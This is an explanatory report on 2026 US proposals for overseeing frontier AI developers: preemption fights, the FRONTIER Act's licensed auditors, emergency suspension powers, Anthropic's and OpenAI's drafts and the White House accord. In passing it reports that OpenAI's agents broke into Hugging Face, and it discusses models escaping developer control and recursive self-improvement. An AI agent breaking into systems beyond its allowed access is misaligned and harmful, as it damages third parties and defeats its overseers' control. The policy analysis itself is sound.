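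In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act, which targeted discrimination by AI systems, would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's reply that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

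The administration may have achieved more through pressure than through legal argument. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and Elon Musk's xAI's suits against the original. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's SB 53. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, and New York and Illinois still enacted frontier AI laws.

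### Two proposals in June 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June, two proposals offered more substantial federal rules in return for preemption.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls its approach "reverse federalism". States try out rules first, then Congress adopts the ones they agree on and bars states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Some would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organizations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers.

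Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. If CAISI were overstretched, a company could therefore wait for the deadline to pass and release its model without a completed review. That is a real possibility, since CAISI's director left in July 2026 after three months in the job.

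OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". That wording leaves room for a narrower safe harbor, but OpenAI did not ask for the liability protection that was supposed to get developers to accept private oversight. It may have judged the request hopeless after California dropped the idea, or it may fear lawsuits less than Ball's plan assumed.

The blueprint's incident rule covers only deployed models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month, they were running on two models, one of them an internal prototype, so a law with that wording might not have required a report of the break-in.

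The other proposal was the draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, tell federal regulators about critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at AI model development, but they could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws.

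Ball's 2025 draft bill also had a three-year limit on state laws, but no audits. Lau and colleagues say the June draft would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not have. Lau and colleagues are more likely right, because the sponsors named the same three laws as the target of their next bill.

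Preemption drew most of the criticism. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" in a statement that ArcaMax published. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the provision to get courts to strike down other state measures.

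The sponsors gained an argument for acting anyway that month, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Trahan said appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Ball was making much the same complaint.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, three Republican and three Democratic representatives, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turns the June draft's part on frontier models into a bill. It leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

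The US House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers. Each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
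| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework is adequate |

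The spending tests reflect Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to identify companies by what they spend on AI. But the bill also keeps a revenue test and a computing test, so a company that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would still avoid the duties of a large developer, although the proposal was meant to reach such companies.

Under SB 53, a developer can comply easily by promising little, and the two kinds of audit address this weakness. The yearly auditor would check whether a company keeps its promises. The IVO, which must report at least every six months, would also judge whether the promises are good enough. Large developers below the top tier would not need an IVO, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every framework, so promising only to consider outside testing might no longer be enough.

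#### The standard for "acceptable" risk

The IVO must decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, welcomes this as "one public standard" for developers and auditors.

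Putting the standard in the statute is closer to the regulatory markets of Hadfield and Clark than to Ball's framework, in which each private body writes its own standard. But the standard is loose. If an IVO estimates that a model will bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of that catastrophe, especially if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers. The result also depends on the estimated probability of an event that has never happened, and an IVO that estimated 5% instead of 1% would reject the model.

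#### From a bad report to a fix

If an IVO gives a company a report on March 1 that finds the company's safeguards against biological misuse inadequate, the company has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has a week to say whether the plan is enough. By March 31 the company must send a summary, including the IVO's opinion, to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

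The company can be fined for missing these steps, but the bill does not explicitly make rejecting the IVO's advice a violation. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections. Otherwise, the main pressure to follow the advice would come from publicity, the risk of lawsuits and the government's power to suspend a dangerous model.

Fines under the FRONTIER Act could be much larger than under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a violation separately, so a company that went 60 days without a promised safeguard could owe up to $60 million. SB 53 doesn't say how to count a violation that lasts for weeks. Incidents would also be easier to identify under the FRONTIER Act, because losing control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have required a report, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

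### A shield for the auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, victims could not sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. The Act would not protect developers from lawsuits.

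This reverses Ball's original proposal, which offered developers liability protection to get them to volunteer. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest companies to take part, so they don't need that incentive. Auditors do, because they might refuse the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. A small nonprofit auditor could not pay a share of the damages from a billion-dollar disaster anyway, so victims would lose less from protecting auditors than from protecting developers.

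The main penalty for a careless auditor is therefore the loss of its license. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the IVO has verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the "vigilant incentive" in Bova and colleagues' game model, which takes money back from regulators that miss careless companies. The revocation rule gives auditors a strong reason to report problems, but it could also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to spot.

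A developer would still choose its own IVO, an arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat's pollution audits to report what their clients wanted. To guard against this, the bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and it lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. These further assessments are similar to the repeat measurements used in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't say how often the Under Secretary must order them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the market for IVOs is competitive and independent.

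Ball wanted a commission with several members to grant licenses, and a law limiting what it could consider. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to one official, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and advised by expert panels. The Under Secretary must judge "every element" of an auditor's plan adequate before granting a license, so an administration that disliked an auditor could deny it a license by finding fault with one part of its plan.

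Even so, people whose views are close to Ball's have praised the bill. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a nonresident fellow, calls it the most promising proposal to date for governing frontier risks. He likes that it licenses organizations to judge frameworks and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

### Who could stop a release?

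Ball's private bodies could not stop a release, but the FRONTIER Act lets the government do so. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even if the company uses it only internally.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed if new findings supported it. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for weeks.

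The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to the June episode, in which companies could not find out what rules they had to satisfy. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as trade policy.

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine frontier models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Commerce could not block a model itself and would have to ask a federal court to do so. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent, about as large as those SB 53 covers, and caused by a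 bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also have displaced some state laws, including SB 53.

A judge is a better safeguard against political misuse, which Anthropic had reason to fear after what happened to its models in June. But the government would have to prove its case before it could stop anything, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it act first. The difference matters most for a model that is already out or about to be released.

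AI safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it could make it harder to "block and suspend model deployments" than under current law. The draft also went less far than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in June, when he called for mandatory outside testing that would let governments block high-risk releases. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

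Registration may also be a weaker check than a license. Ball's commission would examine whether a private body was competent and could shut it down, whereas a register can be little more than a list. Reports of the leaked draft do not explain how Anthropic's register would work.

### A single regulator or a voluntary accord

While Congress was considering licensed auditors, Bloomberg reported in July that the White House might create one independent regulator for the whole industry. It would vet AI models "with industry input" and be modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

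This regulator would have no competitors, like the industry body Google was proposing, whereas Ball's plan depends on developers being able to switch overseers. FINRA's power comes largely from federal law, which in effect requires brokers to join, so the White House could not create an equally powerful body for AI without Congress.

The administration settled for a weaker, voluntary accord, which Trump signed at the White House on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Lau and colleagues report that participating companies promise to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent outside auditors and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord.

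The accord is a little like Ball's system because it uses an outside auditor, but no public body decides who qualifies as an auditor or can dismiss a bad one. Developers gain no legal protection by joining. The accord's force depends on how embarrassing it would be to break it. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might also face the FTC, which can act against deceptive claims. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and in October it demanded documents about their safeguards and marketing.

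Cooperation without a statute also carries antitrust risk. In September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development. The suit concerns their pledges to slow down, not the accord, but competitors that agree on safety limits among themselves could face similar claims. A regulator with authority from Congress would give them more protection.

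The Senate did not provide that authority in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Rand Paul objected to the "kill switch" bill, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill for 45 days of access to new models before their release. Trump's executive order of June 2 had asked developers to voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

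Trump's next step was a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early October Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it is due around the start of February 2027.

### Would a federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced (H.R. 9925) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for this bar. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia criticized the bill at a December 1 panel for a three-year limit on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft, so he has more reason to object to the introduced bill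 than he seemed to think.

The word "new" could lead to a dispute in court. California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it was already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive either way, since the clause covers what developers disclose, not what their employees may report.

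The bill also sets no later start date for preemption, yet it gives large developers up to a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. The state rules might be unenforceable in the meantime. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

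On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum rather than a maximum. States could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, which would override weaker ones. Politico reported that the new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, which means AI doing most of the work of building its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau and colleagues). As of November 29, her office had not released the full text.

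It would not always be obvious which law is more protective. SB 53 has the weaker deadline for reporting incidents, usually 15 days against 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. But SB 53 would require a published framework from a company that has $600 million in annual revenue, spends $200 million a year on AI development and has trained a model above the computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company has spent only $600 million in three years. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole, rule by rule or company by company. Trahan could avoid many lawsuits by saying which comparison she wants.

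Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that businesses need one consistent national standard. His group estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The few laws on frontier safety apply to a handful of companies, so preempting them would account for only a small part of any saving.

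Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts in the usual way. If Congress did so, a floor and a ceiling would have similar effects at first. They would differ once a new danger appeared and a state wanted to respond before Congress did.

### The proposals compared

The table covers protection from lawsuits over harm that an AI model causes. "Not reported" means that public accounts of a draft do not mention the point.

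| Proposal | Who audits | Who approves the auditors | Penalties | Protection from lawsuits | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | States may lose federal money | None | None directly, but the federal government may sue |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | A yearly outside auditor, plus technical assessors for some developers | CAISI certifies the technical assessors | Unspecified | No "blanket" safe harbor | Displaces it |
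| Great American AI Act draft, June | Outside auditors, twice a year | Not reported | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not reported | Displaces it for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | A yearly compliance auditor, plus an IVO for the largest companies | The Under Secretary licenses the IVOs | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | For IVOs only | Displaces its disclosure and reporting rules, with no end date |
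| White House accord, September | Outside auditors | Nobody | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluators | The Commerce Department registers them | Not reported | Not reported | Displaces it, though Anthropic has promised new wording |
| Trahan's rewrite, November | As in the FRONTIER Act, with added audits of recursive self-improvement | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported | Leaves its stricter rules in place |

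### After the 2026 election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The election result makes a pure ceiling much less likely. Democrats can keep such a bill from reaching a vote, and they no longer have to accept preemption to have audits or incident reporting considered. A liability shield for developers is also less likely, though no leading proposal contained one even before the election. Mandatory audits and wider incident reporting should now pass the House more easily.

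They will be harder to enact. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Trump promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry.

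Trahan's rewrite may make this harder. The original bargain gave companies a single set of rules in exchange for audits. With a federal floor, they would be audited and still face stricter state laws, so the industry would have less reason to lobby Republicans for the bill. The bill would also lose a Republican sponsor if Obernolte left. A compromise is still possible, such as a ceiling for incident reports only, where duplicate paperwork helps nobody, and a floor for everything else.

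Some Republicans may be willing to compromise. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas as one of its three chairs. He had already joined Democrat Ted Lieu in proposing that developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to shut them down. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their choice of candidates, but that question covers electricity bills and land use as well as catastrophic risk.

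Democrats have not settled who will lead their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader after a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and they and allied groups have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

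The election may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in Utah's Republican primary, plans to bring back his bill. Each new state frontier law would give companies another reason to want a national standard, and its supporters another reason to resist a federal ceiling on state rules. If Congress does nothing, the first compulsory outside audits of American frontier developers will take place under Illinois's law in 2028.
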